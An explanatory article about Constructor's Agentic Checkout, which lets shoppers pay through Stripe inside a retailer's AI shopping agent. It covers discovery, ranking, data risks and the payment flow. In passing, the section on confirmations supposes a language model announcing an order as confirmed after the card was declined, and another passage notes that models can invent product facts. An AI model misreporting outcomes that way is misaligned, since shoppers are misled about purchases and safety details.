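# Constructor's Agentic Checkout: paying through Stripe inside a retailer's AI shopping agent

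## What Constructor launched in October 2026

Agentic Checkout is a payment feature for the AI shopping assistants that retailers run on their own websites and apps. Constructor, a San Francisco company that sells product search and recommendation software to online retailers, launched it with the payments company Stripe on 5 October 2026. For example, a shopper chatting with the assistant about running shoes can pay for a pair in the chat instead of going to the shop's separate checkout pages.

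Two Constructor products have the feature, according to *Constructor launches Stripe-powered agentic checkout* (Bacudo, 2026). The AI Shopping Agent takes broad requests, such as help with an outfit or with planning meals. The AI Product Insights Agent answers questions about a single product on that product's detail page, such as how the sizes run or what the ingredients are.

The October launch added checkout as a last step to two agents that retailers could already buy. The Shopping Agent was on sale through Amazon's AWS Marketplace by July 2025, according to the news list on Constructor's website, and Constructor unveiled the Product Insights Agent that November (Constructor, 2025).

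The industry uses "agentic" for software in which an AI model carries out steps of a task as well as answering questions. The word is generous here, because in Bacudo's description the shopper asks, narrows the options and pays, and the agent never decides to buy anything. Agentic Checkout is therefore much more limited than a personal AI agent, which works for the consumer and can buy from many shops.

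Nearly all the public detail comes from Constructor, directly or through trade reporters. PYMNTS's *Constructor Teams With Stripe to Debut Agentic Checkout Tool* (2026) and Bacudo's fuller account on the trade site eCommerceNews both appeared on the day of the launch. Bacudo's account includes no independent test of the product or interview with a retailer.

### The two companies

Constructor sells product discovery software, which retailers use to run search, browsing and recommendations in their shops. If a shop stocks four hundred waterproof jackets, the software determines which dozen appear first when someone searches for one. Constructor also sells software that orders category pages, runs product quizzes and fills gaps in product data. According to Constructor, Eli Finkelshteyn, now the chief executive, and Dan McCormick founded the company in 2015. Its customers include Sephora, Under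 Armour, The Very Group, White Stuff, Target Australia and AMI Paris.

Constructor's systems handled 322 billion product discovery interactions in the financial year to 31 January 2026, or more than 10,000 a second by eCommerceNews's calculation. The total includes searches, page views and similar interactions across all its customers' shops, so it doesn't show how many people talk to the shopping agents.

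Retailers most likely pay Constructor a recurring fee. For the same year, Constructor (2026) reported 82% growth in its customer base and 96% gross revenue retention, and companies that report gross revenue retention usually sell subscriptions. It is the share of last year's recurring revenue that existing customers still pay, not counting any additional purchases. Constructor also has an advertising product. A March 2025 press release on the marketing site The Agile Brand Guide covers its sponsored listings, which are advertisements that a retailer places among its search results.

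Stripe is a payment processor, a company that transfers payments from a shopper's card or account to the seller. When the shopper enters a card number, the processor sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the request, and the processor passes the answer back to the seller within seconds. The processor also checks for signs that the card is stolen. If the payment is approved, the seller receives the money later, minus a fee.

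Stripe now calls itself a "programmable financial services company". Besides card processing, it sells billing, fraud prevention and financial reporting services, and millions of businesses use it, according to FinTech Global's *Stripe launches Agentic Commerce Suite for AI-driven sales*. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* puts the company's annual payment volume at over a trillion dollars.

Stripe also runs Link, a consumer wallet that stores payment details for reuse across shops. Shoppers can pay with Link in Agentic Checkout, or use other methods that Bacudo does not list.

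*Constructor*, an undated entry in Stripe's partner directory, describes Stripe and Constructor's joint aim of taking shoppers from discovery to completed purchase "within agents", both on-site and in outside assistants such as ChatGPT. The October launch delivers only the on-site part.

### The old path and the new one

An on-site shopping agent is an AI assistant that a retailer runs on its own site or app to help shoppers find and choose products. Consumers have started taking their shopping questions to general chatbots, and, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026), retailers want to own that conversation. When shoppers ask their questions on the retailer's own site, the retailer keeps both the conversation and any sale that follows.

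Checkout covers the steps from choosing a product to completing a paid order, and payment is only one of them. The shopper opens the cart, gives a name and address, and picks a delivery option. The shop calculates shipping and tax. The shopper enters payment details, the processor gets an answer from the bank, and the shop shows a confirmation and sends the order to be packed. Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite*, which is about selling through outside AI agents, lists taxes, shipping calculations, order management and fulfilment as jobs that a shop's systems must handle for such sales. The same jobs exist when the shop uses its own agent.

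Until October 2026, shoppers could not check out inside Constructor's agents. Retail Times described a typical case from a grocer's site, when the product was called AI Shopping Assistant. A shopper asks for a dessert for someone who likes strawberries and can't eat gluten. The assistant produces a recipe from what the grocer has in stock and suggests a product for each ingredient, such as organic milk for a shopper who tends to buy organic. The shopper then adds everything to the cart from the recipe page.

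The assistant's part ended there. The shopper still had to leave the conversation, open the cart and go through the usual checkout pages. Shoppers can give up at any of these pages, for example because the delivery charge is higher than expected or the site requires a password they have forgotten.

Many other assistants worked the same way. *Agentic commerce under the hood*, a talk by Stripe staff, lists website assistants, chatbots and AI-driven browsers among the places where companies now embed AI shopping. According to the talk, some of these handle only discovery and redirect the shopper to the business's site to pay, though many had begun to experiment with their own checkout.

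With Agentic Checkout, a shopper can describe a need, narrow the options, ask about a product, and pay through Link or another method, all in the same conversational interface. On a product detail page, the exchange can be very short. A shopper might ask whether a jumper runs small, get an answer, and buy it there.

This probably helps shoppers more in the Shopping Agent than in the Product Insights Agent. A product detail page ordinarily has an add-to-cart button, so a buyer using the Product Insights Agent was already close to the checkout. A conversation with the Shopping Agent can begin before the shopper has any product in mind, and the old handover ended the conversation just as the shopper had found one. The change probably also helps first-time visitors with a Link account more than regular customers whose address and card are on file with the retailer, since those customers already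 had a quick checkout before October.

Bacudo's account doesn't cover where in the chat the shopper gives an address or chooses a delivery date, or whether a single payment can include several products. The strawberry dessert needs several ingredients, so a checkout limited to one product at a time would be of little use to a grocer.

### Which claims an outsider can check

Constructor says the feature is available worldwide, meaning that any retailer using Constructor's agents can turn it on by updating a piece of Constructor's software and adding the retailer's Stripe credentials. Because the retailer needs a Stripe account, the feature is limited to countries where Stripe accepts sellers. Availability also doesn't mean that shoppers in any particular country are using it. A Constructor customer could test the claim in an afternoon, while anyone else can test it one shop at a time by opening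 a retailer's agent and looking for a way to pay.

Constructor also claims, as Bacudo reports, to be the first company to offer a checkout that runs on Stripe inside a retailer's own shopping agent. The claim covers only checkouts that run on Stripe, not every checkout inside an on-site agent, and it can hold only if "offer" means providing a ready-made product. Stripe was already pitching retailers a do-it-yourself version. Stripe's *Agent-ready retail* recommends the company's agent toolkit for putting payments into on-site agents, for example by adding payment links to a chat. A retailer with a few developers could have built something similar without announcing it. One earlier product from another vendor would refute Constructor's claim, but confirming it would take a survey of the whole market. For now, the claim rests on Constructor's word and on how its rivals' products compare.

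Constructor has promised to extend Agentic Checkout to more parts of retailers' sites and apps, but Bacudo reports no date or list of places, so the promise can't be checked yet. Search results and category pages are natural candidates, given Constructor's other products, but that is a guess.

Constructor claims in the announcement's headline and subtitle, as they appear in The Agile Brand Guide's *Constructor Launches Agentic Checkout, Powered by Stripe* (2026), that the feature eliminates "a key point of friction" and reduces distractions on the way to a purchase. Bacudo writes more cautiously that keeping checkout in the conversation "may reduce the number of steps". Bacudo's claim is the better one to rely on, because anyone can check it by counting the steps on a live site. Showing that fewer steps lead to more completed orders would require comparing shoppers who had the feature with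 similar shoppers who did not. Constructor offered no such comparison at the launch. It quoted figures on how many people use AI for shopping, which do not measure the feature's effect on orders.

### What Constructor left out

No retailer appears in the launch coverage as a live user of Agentic Checkout. Sephora, Under Armour and other familiar names appear only as customers of Constructor in general. Bacudo writes that companies using both Constructor and Stripe "can now connect the two systems", but does not say that any have done so.

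Constructor's *Agentic commerce*, a page promoting its agents, quotes the chief information officer of the department store chain Belk on revenue increases and new reasons for shoppers to visit. The lighting retailer Lightopia is on record as using Constructor's Product Insights Agent. Both retailers would be sensible places to look for the new checkout, though neither has a stated link to it.

The price is also missing. Constructor might include the feature in its existing fee, charge extra for it, or take a cut of each order, and these options would suit very different retailers. Stripe's processing fee is added in any case. Bacudo reports that a retailer using another processor can turn on Stripe for the agent alone and keep its other payment arrangements. This is convenient, but the retailer would then be running two processors, and without a price it is hard to say how many extra sales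 would justify the trouble.

The absence of results is the most telling gap, though it is easy to read too much into it. A feature can't have a sales record on the day it comes out, but companies often run a pilot first. Constructor did so for the Product Insights Agent, which it announced with Lightopia's figures for additions to the cart and purchases (Constructor, 2025). It launched Agentic Checkout without comparable figures from any retailer. There may have been no pilot, or the retailer may have preferred not to share its results. Constructor does publish sales figures in *Turn Shopper Intent Into Revenue With AI Agents Built for Conversational Commerce*, but they are for the two agents and don't measure the effect of the checkout.

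Little new information about Agentic Checkout has appeared since the launch. On 19 November, Constructor (2026) announced its next product, Commerce AEO. AEO stands for answer engine optimisation, which means getting a shop's products into chatbots' answers. The software tracks visitors who arrive from ChatGPT, Claude or a personal AI agent such as Meta's Muse, and records whether they buy. *Constructor launches Commerce AEO for AI-driven retail sales* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the same six customers as in October and does not mention Agentic Checkout.

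Seven weeks is a short time for retailers to adopt the feature, and many freeze changes to their checkout before the Christmas season, when a fault costs the most. A retailer that liked the idea in October could reasonably have put it off until the new year. From outside, slow uptake would look the same as no uptake, as would a handful of shops switching the feature on without announcing it.

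## How the shopping agents find products and answer questions

To find products worth buying, both of Constructor's agents combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with the retailer's own data. The model can interpret ordinary language and has general knowledge, but it has no information about a particular shop's current products or prices. Those facts come from the shop's catalogue, a database that lists each product with its price, stock level and attributes such as colour and fabric.

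The agents also use data on shoppers' behaviour. Constructor collects page visits, clicks, additions to the cart, purchases and returns on a retailer's site, and uses them to predict which products a given shopper will find attractive. The company has described this prediction in detail for the retail staff who use its software. It is much vaguer about the language models, which it doesn't name.

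### From a request to a set of products

In an August 2025 blog post, Constructor gives the example of a shopper who types "Show outfits for an outdoor wedding in 90-degree weather" (90 °F is about 32 °C). A search engine that only matched words would struggle, because few suits have "90-degree weather" in their description and the word "wedding" would bring up bridal gowns.

The agent handles such a request in five phases, which Constructor's *Learn about AI Shopping Agent* illustrates with a camping trip to the Blue Ridge Mountains in March. The shopper first types the request or picks a ready-made prompt. The agent then works out which kinds of product could be relevant, using the catalogue's categories and attributes and any buying guides the retailer has uploaded. For the wedding, that might mean dresses, suits and sandals, with attributes such as "linen" or "short sleeve".

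Next, the agent sends the refined request to the language models for general knowledge. In the camping example, they could supply average temperatures in the mountains and the difference between a three-season and a four-season tent. For a wedding in hot weather, they could add that linen is cooler than wool and that guests shouldn't wear white.

Constructor's software then checks the models' suggestions against the catalogue. If the models recommend a waterproof tent and the camper has $150 to spend, the software looks for waterproof tents under $150 that are in stock. If it finds few, the agent may offer a nearby price range or a related category. The ranking software puts the remaining products in order for the individual shopper. The agent then replies with text and products, which it can sort into categories such as shoes and dresses.

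The catalogue check works well to prevent recommendations of products that the shop doesn't sell, but it does much less to prevent bad advice. If a language model wrongly suggested that polyester was the coolest fabric, the shop's polyester suits would pass the check and the shopper would see them.

Constructor doesn't say how its agent turns a request into catalogue searches, or how many searches an outfit takes. The usual method is to run a language model in a loop with tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a product search. The model calls a tool, receives the results, and then calls another tool or writes the answer. Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* recommends this design for agents built on Claude, the company's AI model. The agent in *Conversational Product Discovery*, from Constructor's rival Coveo, has a similar design. It classifies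 the shopper's intent, calls tools to fetch products, and can broaden the search if the first attempt finds too little. A wedding outfit would probably take at least one search for clothes and another for shoes. Constructor's agent may well use this design too, but that is an inference from how other companies build theirs.

### Choosing which products come first

A large shop may stock hundreds of thousands of products, but a chat has room for only a few. Search software narrows them down through retrieval, which picks out the candidates, and ranking, which puts them in order.

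Many search engines find products by comparing words or meanings. To compare meanings, the software converts the query and each product description into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "lightweight summer suit" is close to "linen two-piece" even though they share no words.

According to Constructor's *Learn about Search*, its search finds candidate products mainly through clickstream (behaviour) data and an analysis of the query's meaning. If shoppers who search for "summer suit" keep buying a particular linen jacket, the jacket can become a candidate even if its description doesn't include the word "summer". When a query has too little behaviour data, the search falls back on vectors and keywords. Retailers can use the dashboard described in Constructor's *View item recall and ranking details in Interact* to see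 how a product got into the results, including whether the software corrected a spelling or treated "ladies" as "womens".

This approach should work best for short, common searches, because thousands of people type "jeans" but hardly anyone types the same sentence about a wedding in hot weather. The agent could get around this by rewriting the sentence as several short searches. Constructor also trains its models across several retailers, according to its marketing paper *Journey of a Query*, so shoppers at one shop may already have used a phrase that is new to another.

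The same paper describes a search for "rain cloud diffuser", a cloud-shaped humidifier that became popular on TikTok. At one leading retailer, the search returned 360 products, including a steam mop and a hair dryer, and the few that fitted the description came after the fourth page. Constructor picked the example to make conventional search look bad, but it is right that ranking can only reorder what retrieval has found, so it can't add a product that retrieval missed. Such a failure would matter more in a chat, where the first reply may contain only a handful of products.

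Constructor ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of each product's general popularity, its fit with the query, its past performance for that query, its category's past performance and the shopper's own history on the site. People who search for "milk" mostly buy dairy milk, so dairy products move ahead of coconut milk, and even a new organic dairy brand with no sales history benefits. Constructor doesn't publish the weights.

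Another model then re-scores the leading candidates with slower calculations. It can consider the shopper's device and location, recent trends, price, availability and reviews, and it can rank new products higher so that they have a chance to build up a record. Constructor retrains its models several times a day. The retailer's own rules apply last, and staff can use them to push a brand up, hide it or fix a product in a given position. Constructor describes these rules for search and category pages, and it isn't clear whether they also apply to the agent's replies.

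The retailer chooses the goal of the ranking, which could be conversions, revenue per visitor or profit. None of these measures how well a product fits the shopper's request, such as whether a suit will keep a wedding guest cool. People tend to buy what meets their needs, so the retailer's and shopper's interests usually coincide, but the first product listed isn't necessarily the best fit.

Like Constructor, Apple combines behaviour with meaning in its App Store search. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the App Store ranks results both by what users tend to click or download and by how well an app's text fits the query. Apple had too few expert judgements of that fit, so it added judgements generated by a language model.

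Constructor also offers retailers language models that review search results before the shopper sees them. Constructor's *LLM filtering and burying models* gives the example of a search for "shirt dress" that also brings up dress shirts, which the models remove or move down. The models leave a product in place if enough shoppers have bought it or added it to the cart after the same search. Sectionals, for example, stay in the results for "sofa" because people who search for that term often buy them.

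The exemption makes sense for sofas but would be a poor rule for a shopper with coeliac disease, because a popular loaf may still contain gluten. *INSPIRE*, a paper from Walmart by Desai, Yao and colleagues, points out that grocery searches are typically short and often omit critical preferences. One of its examples is "schar white bread". Schär is a gluten-free brand, so ordinary white bread would be the wrong result. An agent has an advantage over a search box here, because the shopper can explain the requirement in conversation.

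### Follow-up requests

In an example from Constructor's documentation, a shopper asks the Shopping Agent for something to wear to a summer wedding and looks at lightweight suits. When the shopper later returns and asks for casual clothes with short sleeves, the agent can still use the earlier conversation.

The agent can use earlier messages only if the retailer's developers have set it up to do so. According to Constructor's *Implement AI Shopping Agent*, each conversation has an identifier, the thread_id, which the retailer's site must send with every new message. If the site leaves it out, Constructor's system starts a new conversation and handles the request for short sleeves without the earlier mention of a wedding. The identifier exists only for shops that have the conversational setting turned on, so a shop could have an agent that treats every message as the first. That would be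 a problem in product search and a worse one with a checkout in the chat, where a shopper might type "I'll take the blue one" and the agent would not know which product they meant.

### Questions about a single product

The Product Insights Agent's task is easier because the shopper is already looking at the product. When someone asks whether a jumper runs small, a language model interprets the question and chooses which source to consult. Constructor's *Learn about Product Insights Agent* lists the product's description and attributes, customer reviews, and the retailer's articles and guides as sources. For a question about fit, the agent might combine a product description that includes "true to size" with reviews from customers who found the size chart accurate. For a question about ingredients, the obvious source is the product's description or an ingredients field in the catalogue.

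According to Constructor, the agent can also use images, size charts and manufacturers' documents, and look for information beyond the retailer's site. But Constructor's *Implement Product Insights Agent* requires only a name, an identification number and a description for each product. Reviews and guides are optional, though Constructor recommends sending all the product data that appears on the page. The quality of answers could therefore differ greatly between shops that use the same agent.

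Many shoppers won't know what to ask, so the agent suggests questions. Constructor says its software tests these questions continuously. It generates a set from the product information, shows them evenly across page views, and records which ones shoppers click and which ones correlate with purchases. It uses the questions that shoppers type themselves to write the next set. Each answer also comes with three follow-up questions.

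A selection process like this could favour questions whose answers make the product look good. "Does it shrink in the wash?" may be the most useful question about a wool jumper, but if the answer puts buyers off, the question will be only weakly linked to sales. Constructor doesn't say how heavily it weighs purchases when choosing questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The agent can also suggest other products. If a shopper asks what goes with a lamp, a small program classifies the request as one for complementary products, alternatives or both. Constructor's recommendation engine then supplies candidates, which a language model filters and reorders.

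Constructor is less clear about what the agent does when none of its sources contains the answer. For a question about returns policy, the agent can at least refer the shopper to the right page. For other questions, it could fall back on the language model's general knowledge. That is fine for a question about which detergent to use on silk, but dangerous when a shopper asks whether a particular cake contains nuts, because the model may have no information about that cake.

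The usual safeguard is to instruct the model to answer only from the text it has retrieved, and otherwise to reply that the information isn't available. In its August 2025 post, Constructor recommends limits on responses, fallback procedures and human help for sensitive cases for shopping agents in general, but the post doesn't give the settings for Constructor's own agents. Anyone can test a live agent by asking about a detail that the product page omits.

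### A faster payment for the wrong product

Constructor's chief executive, Eli Finkelshteyn, said at the launch that agentic shopping needs excellent discovery "and then" excellent checkout, Bacudo reports. He has a commercial interest in saying so because his company sells discovery software, but simple arithmetic supports his claim.

A faster checkout adds more orders when more shoppers reach it, and the shopping agent largely determines how many do. Suppose 1,000 shoppers talk to an agent, 200 of them find something they want to buy, and half of those complete the checkout, so the shop gets 100 orders. Raising the completion rate from 50% to 60% would add 20 orders. If the agent were worse at finding products and only 100 shoppers wanted to buy, the same improvement would add 10.

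Stripe makes a similar point about outside AI agents. Danny Smith, who leads Stripe's solution architects for agentic commerce, says in Constellation Research's *How Stripe sees agentic commerce developing* that instant checkout doesn't matter if the agent never discovers the seller's products.

The arithmetic also counts every order as a success, including those that shoppers return. A shopper who buys a jumper because of a wrong answer about its size will probably send it back, and the shop will have paid for delivery both ways. The older path gave the shopper several pages on which to notice the mistake, and quick payment in the chat removes some of those chances.

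### Missing attributes, stale stock and invented answers

If the catalogue doesn't list a linen suit's fabric, or the retailer hasn't marked that field as visible to the agent, the agent may never connect the suit with hot weather. Constructor sells a partial remedy called Attribute Enrichment, which uses generative AI to add attributes to products. Constructor's *What's new in our docs* lists it from November 2024, along with a way for retailers to review the additions. The review is important because if the AI labels a polyester suit as linen and nobody notices, the Shopping Agent's catalogue check will confirm the mistake. Constructor points out that shoppers' questions show retailers which details are missing.

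A retailer can also delete attributes by accident. Constructor's *Catalog upload operations* describes a "delta" upload, which replaces a product's whole record, and a "patch", which changes only the fields in the file. If a retailer sends new stock levels as a delta without the product descriptions, the descriptions are deleted. By default, Constructor rejects uploads that would deactivate more than half the catalogue, but this safeguard counts products, so it would probably not catch missing fields.

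The agent's stock information can go out of date because it works from Constructor's copy of the catalogue. Constructor recommends a full upload once a day and a batch of changes every five minutes. Even if a shop follows this advice, the agent can recommend a linen suit for a few minutes after the last one has sold. If the shop sends only the daily file, the agent could do so for most of a day. Other vendors have the same problem. According to Insider One's *Handle Out-of-Stock Items*, sold-out products can stay in a shop's recommendations until a stored copy refreshes, which happens every 30 minutes. This is a nuisance in an ordinary product recommendation, but a shop that takes payment in the chat needs to check its stock again before charging the customer.

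A language model can state something false as confidently as something true, so a shopper who asks about a coat's lining has no easy way to tell whether the answer is invented. Constructor puts inaccurate responses first in its list of challenges for shopping agents. To address them, it connects the agent to current product and stock data so that the agent can base its answers on that data.

That helps, but an answer can match its source and still be wrong. For example, a review may describe a biscuit as free of nuts, but the manufacturer may have changed the recipe since. Constructor's upload format doesn't require a review's date or the version of the product reviewed, so an answer could rely on an outdated review or apply a comment about the plain biscuit to the hazelnut one. For questions about allergies, an agent would do better to quote the current ingredients list and ignore the reviews.

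### How often the agents are wrong

Constructor's documentation gives no error rate for either agent. General tests of language models would be a poor substitute, because the errors depend on each shop's data and on the instructions Constructor gives the model. For example, a model that does very well on these tests can still give the wrong size for a jumper if the shop's size chart is out of date.

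Constructor mostly measures commercial results. It runs A/B tests, which give different shoppers different versions of the software, to see which version does better on the retailer's goals. It has also reported sales gains for its agents. The Product Insights Agent can record whether shoppers found an answer useful, but they usually rate it before the product arrives. A reassuring but false answer could do well on all of these measures. Returns would be a better test, especially if the retailer separated the products shoppers had asked about from the rest.

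A retailer could measure accuracy directly without much trouble. For the Product Insights Agent, staff could write several hundred questions about real products, including some that the data can't answer, and determine the correct answers by hand. They would then count how often the agent was right, was wrong, or declined to answer. They should count the declined questions because an agent that declined every question would never be wrong. If the agent gave ten wrong answers to 500 questions, the true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 4%.

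The Shopping Agent needs a different test, since there is no single correct outfit for a wedding. Staff could use requests with checkable conditions, such as a short-sleeved shirt under $50 in a medium, and count how many recommended products fail at least one. They would also need to search the catalogue themselves for good products that the agent missed, because an agent that recommended the same shirt to everybody would otherwise get a perfect score as long as the shirt met the conditions.

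## How a purchase is paid for and becomes an order

Once a shopper has chosen a product, the language model has little left to do, and ordinary payment software takes over. To add that software to a Constructor agent, a retailer updates Constructor's user interface library and adds its Stripe credentials, according to Bacudo.

Constructor publishes a user interface library for the Product Insights Agent, with ready-made code for the parts of a web page that people see and click. The library is on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. In a version from before the launch, a developer sets it up with a few lines that identify the retailer's Constructor account, the product, the variation (such as a colour) and, optionally, the conversation to continue. The new version presumably adds the payment form and some settings for Stripe.

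Stripe issues each seller a publishable key, which can appear openly in a web page's code, and a secret key, which can be used to create charges and issue refunds and so must stay on a server. Opening a payment requires a key that is kept secret, so either Constructor or the retailer must hold one on its server, but Bacudo doesn't say which. If Constructor holds it, the retailer is giving its search vendor some power over its Stripe account. A cautious retailer would use one of Stripe's restricted keys, which permit only certain actions.

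Besides these two steps, a retailer new to Stripe must open an account, supply details about the business and connect a bank account. Every retailer must also work out where the agent gets delivery prices and tax, and where paid orders go. Those jobs could easily take longer than updating the library.

### From "I'll take them" to a total

In Constructor's guide to the Shopping Agent, a shopper who selects a recommendation goes to the product detail page, and the guide doesn't describe a checkout. A purchase inside the agent probably works like a Stripe payment on a retailer's own site, and the details below are inferred from that. For example, a shopper in the United States might chat with the agent about running shoes and want a $60 pair in navy, size 9.

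The software first has to identify exactly which pair of shoes the shopper wants. A shoe that comes in six colours and ten sizes is stocked as sixty separate items, each with its own number. Constructor's shared interface components have separate fields for the product and the variation, so a product card can carry one identifier for a pair of golf trousers and another for the navy version. At this stage the data comes from the retailer's catalogue, of which Constructor holds a copy.

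If the shopper presses buttons for navy and size 9, the page can send the right number for that combination. But if the shopper types "the blue ones in a 9", a language model has to turn the words into a number, and it might pick royal blue or a British 9. It is safer for the model to show the size buttons and let the shopper choose. Vercel, a web hosting company, documents a shopping agent that works partly this way. Its model selects from a set of page components, including product cards and a cart summary with tax, total and a checkout button, and the shopper's browser displays them. A shopper who notices a mistake before paying can correct it, but one who notices later has to return the item.

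Next, the retailer needs to make sure it has the shoes. Constructor's copy of the stock figures may be several minutes old, so the retailer should check its own inventory system. Chord's *Stripe Agentic Commerce* describes such a check for sales through outside assistants. In those sales, Chord's order management software verifies the stock and supplies the delivery options while Stripe runs the checkout.

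Even with a live stock check, two shoppers can both see the last pair of shoes and press "pay". Beau Lebens, who runs the e-commerce platform WooCommerce, said in Stripe's talk on agentic commerce that data accurate to the second might not be good enough during a flash sale. The retailer can reserve the pair for a few minutes while one shopper fills in the form. It can also ask the shopper's bank to hold the money (authorisation) and collect it only after confirming the stock (capture). If the shoes are gone, the retailer releases the hold and has no refund to make, although the shopper may see the held amount on their account for a few days.

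The total depends on the shopper's address, because delivery prices and US sales tax both vary by place. Suppose delivery costs $6 and the local sales tax is 8% on shoes and nothing on delivery. A $60 pair of shoes then incurs $4.80 in tax, for a total of $70.80. In a state that also taxes delivery, the total would be $71.28. A European shopper would see a smaller increase over the listed price, because shop prices there normally include tax.

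A server should calculate this amount, using the retailer's tax and delivery systems or Stripe's. The browser shouldn't do this, because a shopper with some technical skill could alter the price their browser sends and buy the shoes for $6. A language model is a poor choice too, since it might misread a price or leave out the tax. According to Stripe's guide to the checkout it manages for agent purchases, the checkout fails if the price the shopper saw differs from the price Stripe would charge, and can fail if tax settings are incomplete. Losing some sales this way is better than charging customers the wrong amount.

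### Why the language model doesn't need the card number

Stripe normally supplies the contents of the payment form, though the form looks like part of the chat. To produce the form, a server sends Stripe a request to open a checkout session, which is a record on Stripe's computers of one attempt to buy something. The session lists the products, quantities, delivery, tax and total, and later records whether the shopper paid. Stripe returns a temporary code that works only for this session, and the shopper's browser uses it to load the form.

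The form's card fields sit in an iframe, a section of the page loaded from another website, in this case Stripe's. Browsers don't let the surrounding page read what someone types there, so the card number goes straight from the shopper's browser to Stripe, and the retailer's page, Constructor's servers and the language model never receive it. Stripe calls these ready-made fields Elements. Retailers used them on ordinary checkout pages long before they appeared in chats, partly because a business that never handles card numbers has far fewer of the card industry's security rules to follow.

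The retailer still gets enough information to recognise the payment later. It can retrieve the card's brand, expiry date and last four digits from a completed session, along with the billing and delivery addresses.

The language model may only have to recognise that "I'll take them" means the shopper wants to pay, and then call a tool that displays the form. The session fixes the amount, so a mistake in the chat can't change the price. If the model writes "$16" above a form for $70.80, the shopper will be confused, but Stripe will still charge $70.80.

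This protection doesn't help shoppers who type their card number into the chat box, as some surely will because they have typed everything else there. The number then goes wherever chat messages go, which may include a language model and the stored record of the conversation. On its product page for the Shopping Agent, Constructor promises that no personally identifiable information reaches the language models. Keeping that promise would require filtering shoppers' messages, and Constructor doesn't explain on the page how such a filter works. Card numbers are fairly easy to filter out because they have a standard length and a built-in check digit. Names and addresses are much harder because a message like "Send them to my sister Ruth at 14 Elm Street" looks like any other sentence, so the delivery address should go into a form as well.

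### Paying with Link or another method

To pay with Link, a shopper enters an email address, confirms it with a code that Stripe sends to their phone, and picks a saved card. Stripe can also fill in the saved address. The shopper doesn't need to have bought from this retailer before, since more than a million businesses accept Link, according to Stripe. Link also has a wallet that AI agents can spend from, but in Agentic Checkout the shopper presses the button to pay.

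Stripe holds the saved card, and the retailer gets the payment and the delivery address. A shopper who can't receive the code, perhaps because they changed their phone number, can still type in a card as a new customer would.

Constructor's "other payment methods" probably resemble those in Stripe's own suite for agent purchases. In their talk, Stripe's staff list the major credit cards, Apple Pay, Google Pay, and the instalment services Klarna and Affirm. The seller decides which of them appear, so two shops with the same agent could offer quite different ways to pay, depending on each retailer's settings and country.

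Some of these methods can take the shopper out of the chat. An instalment service, for example, may send the shopper to its own page to approve the plan and then back to the shop. The shop's page then has to reload the same conversation, using the conversation's identifier. Otherwise the shopper returns to an empty chat and can't tell whether the purchase went through.

Any of these payments can fail. If the shopper's bank declines the card, no money moves, and the form can ask for another card. In Stripe's *Beyond checkout*, a speaker from Klarna says that a declined payment in an agent differs from an abandoned cart, where the shop can email the shopper and try again. This is a fair worry about outside agents, which may be acting while the shopper is doing something else. It matters less on a retailer's own site, where the shopper is looking at the form and can use a different card.

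### When the bank wants proof

Because a thief can fill in a payment form with a stolen card number, banks sometimes ask for proof of identity through a system called 3-D Secure. Stripe sends details of the purchase, such as the amount and the device used, to the shopper's bank. The bank may accept these details as enough, or it may ask the shopper to enter a code or approve the payment in the bank's app.

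Shoppers in Europe face these checks more often than shoppers in the United States. British and EU rules require two of three kinds of evidence for most online card payments: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone), or is (such as a fingerprint). The rules make exceptions for some small or low-risk payments. Stripe sends Link users a code to confirm that they control the Link account, but the bank may still want its own evidence.

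Stripe's payment components can handle the bank's identity check without extra pages from the retailer. The payment pauses, and the bank's screen opens on top of the chat. The bank runs the password or fingerprint check, and Stripe receives only the result. If the shopper fails the check or closes the screen, the payment doesn't go through, and they can try again or use another card.

On a phone, the shopper may have to leave the shop for the banking app and then return. This small interruption weakens the claim that everything happens in one conversation. A phone short of memory may also discard the shop's page while the banking app is open, so a British retailer trying out Agentic Checkout should test this step on an old phone before almost anything else.

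### From payment to parcel

After the payment, a confirmation has to go to the shopper and an order to the warehouse. The confirmation should come from the payment software, not the language model. Such conversations usually end with a confirmation, so the model could easily write "Your order is confirmed!" even after the card was declined.

When a checkout session is completed, Stripe sends a message called a webhook directly from its servers to the retailer's, because the shopper might close their laptop or lose their signal before the browser can report the purchase. Stripe labels the message "checkout.session.completed" and signs it so that the retailer can confirm where it came from. Without that check, someone could forge a message and get shoes without paying. The retailer's software then retrieves the product number, quantity, address and total from the session and creates an order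 for the warehouse to pack.

Connecting Stripe's records to a retailer's order system takes some work. The *Stripe Agentic Commerce Suite overview* from commercetools, which sells e-commerce software, describes two connections for sales through outside agents. One imports paid orders from Stripe, and the other sends later status changes back. For Agentic Checkout, it might be simpler for the shop's existing software to create an unpaid order before the form appears and mark it as paid when Stripe's message arrives. Constructor may use either method or leave the choice to each retailer.

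If the message never arrives, Stripe has collected $70.80 and the warehouse has no order. Stripe resends failed messages, and the retailer can also find missing orders by regularly comparing Stripe's list of completed sessions with its own list of orders. If the message arrives twice, the retailer could ship two pairs of shoes, so it has to check whether it has already processed that session.

Shoppers can cause duplicates too. Alhena, which sells a similar shopping assistant, warns in its documentation that customers tend to click again if the page doesn't visibly change when a product is added to the cart. Repeated clicks on one Stripe form are harmless, because a shopper can complete a session only once. The greater danger in a chat is that a shopper types "did that work?" and gets a second form with its own session. The agent should check what happened to the first form before showing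 another.

### Which Stripe product Constructor probably uses

Stripe has several products that could take the payment for the shoes, and Constructor hasn't said which one Agentic Checkout uses. Constructor's entry in Stripe's partner directory doesn't name the product either.

The name "Agentic Checkout" suggests Stripe's managed checkout for agent purchases. Stripe also calls this product the Agentic Commerce Suite, and Stripe's *Sell through agents with Agentic Commerce Suite* gives the same instructions under that name. A retailer uploads its catalogue to Stripe, and Stripe passes the products to the AI agents the retailer has connected to. When someone buys through one of these agents, Stripe runs the checkout and notifies the retailer.

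However, Stripe currently offers the managed checkout only to sellers in the United States, Canada and 32 European countries and territories. This seems to conflict with Constructor's claim of worldwide availability. Australia is not included, for example, although Target Australia is one of Constructor's best-known customers.

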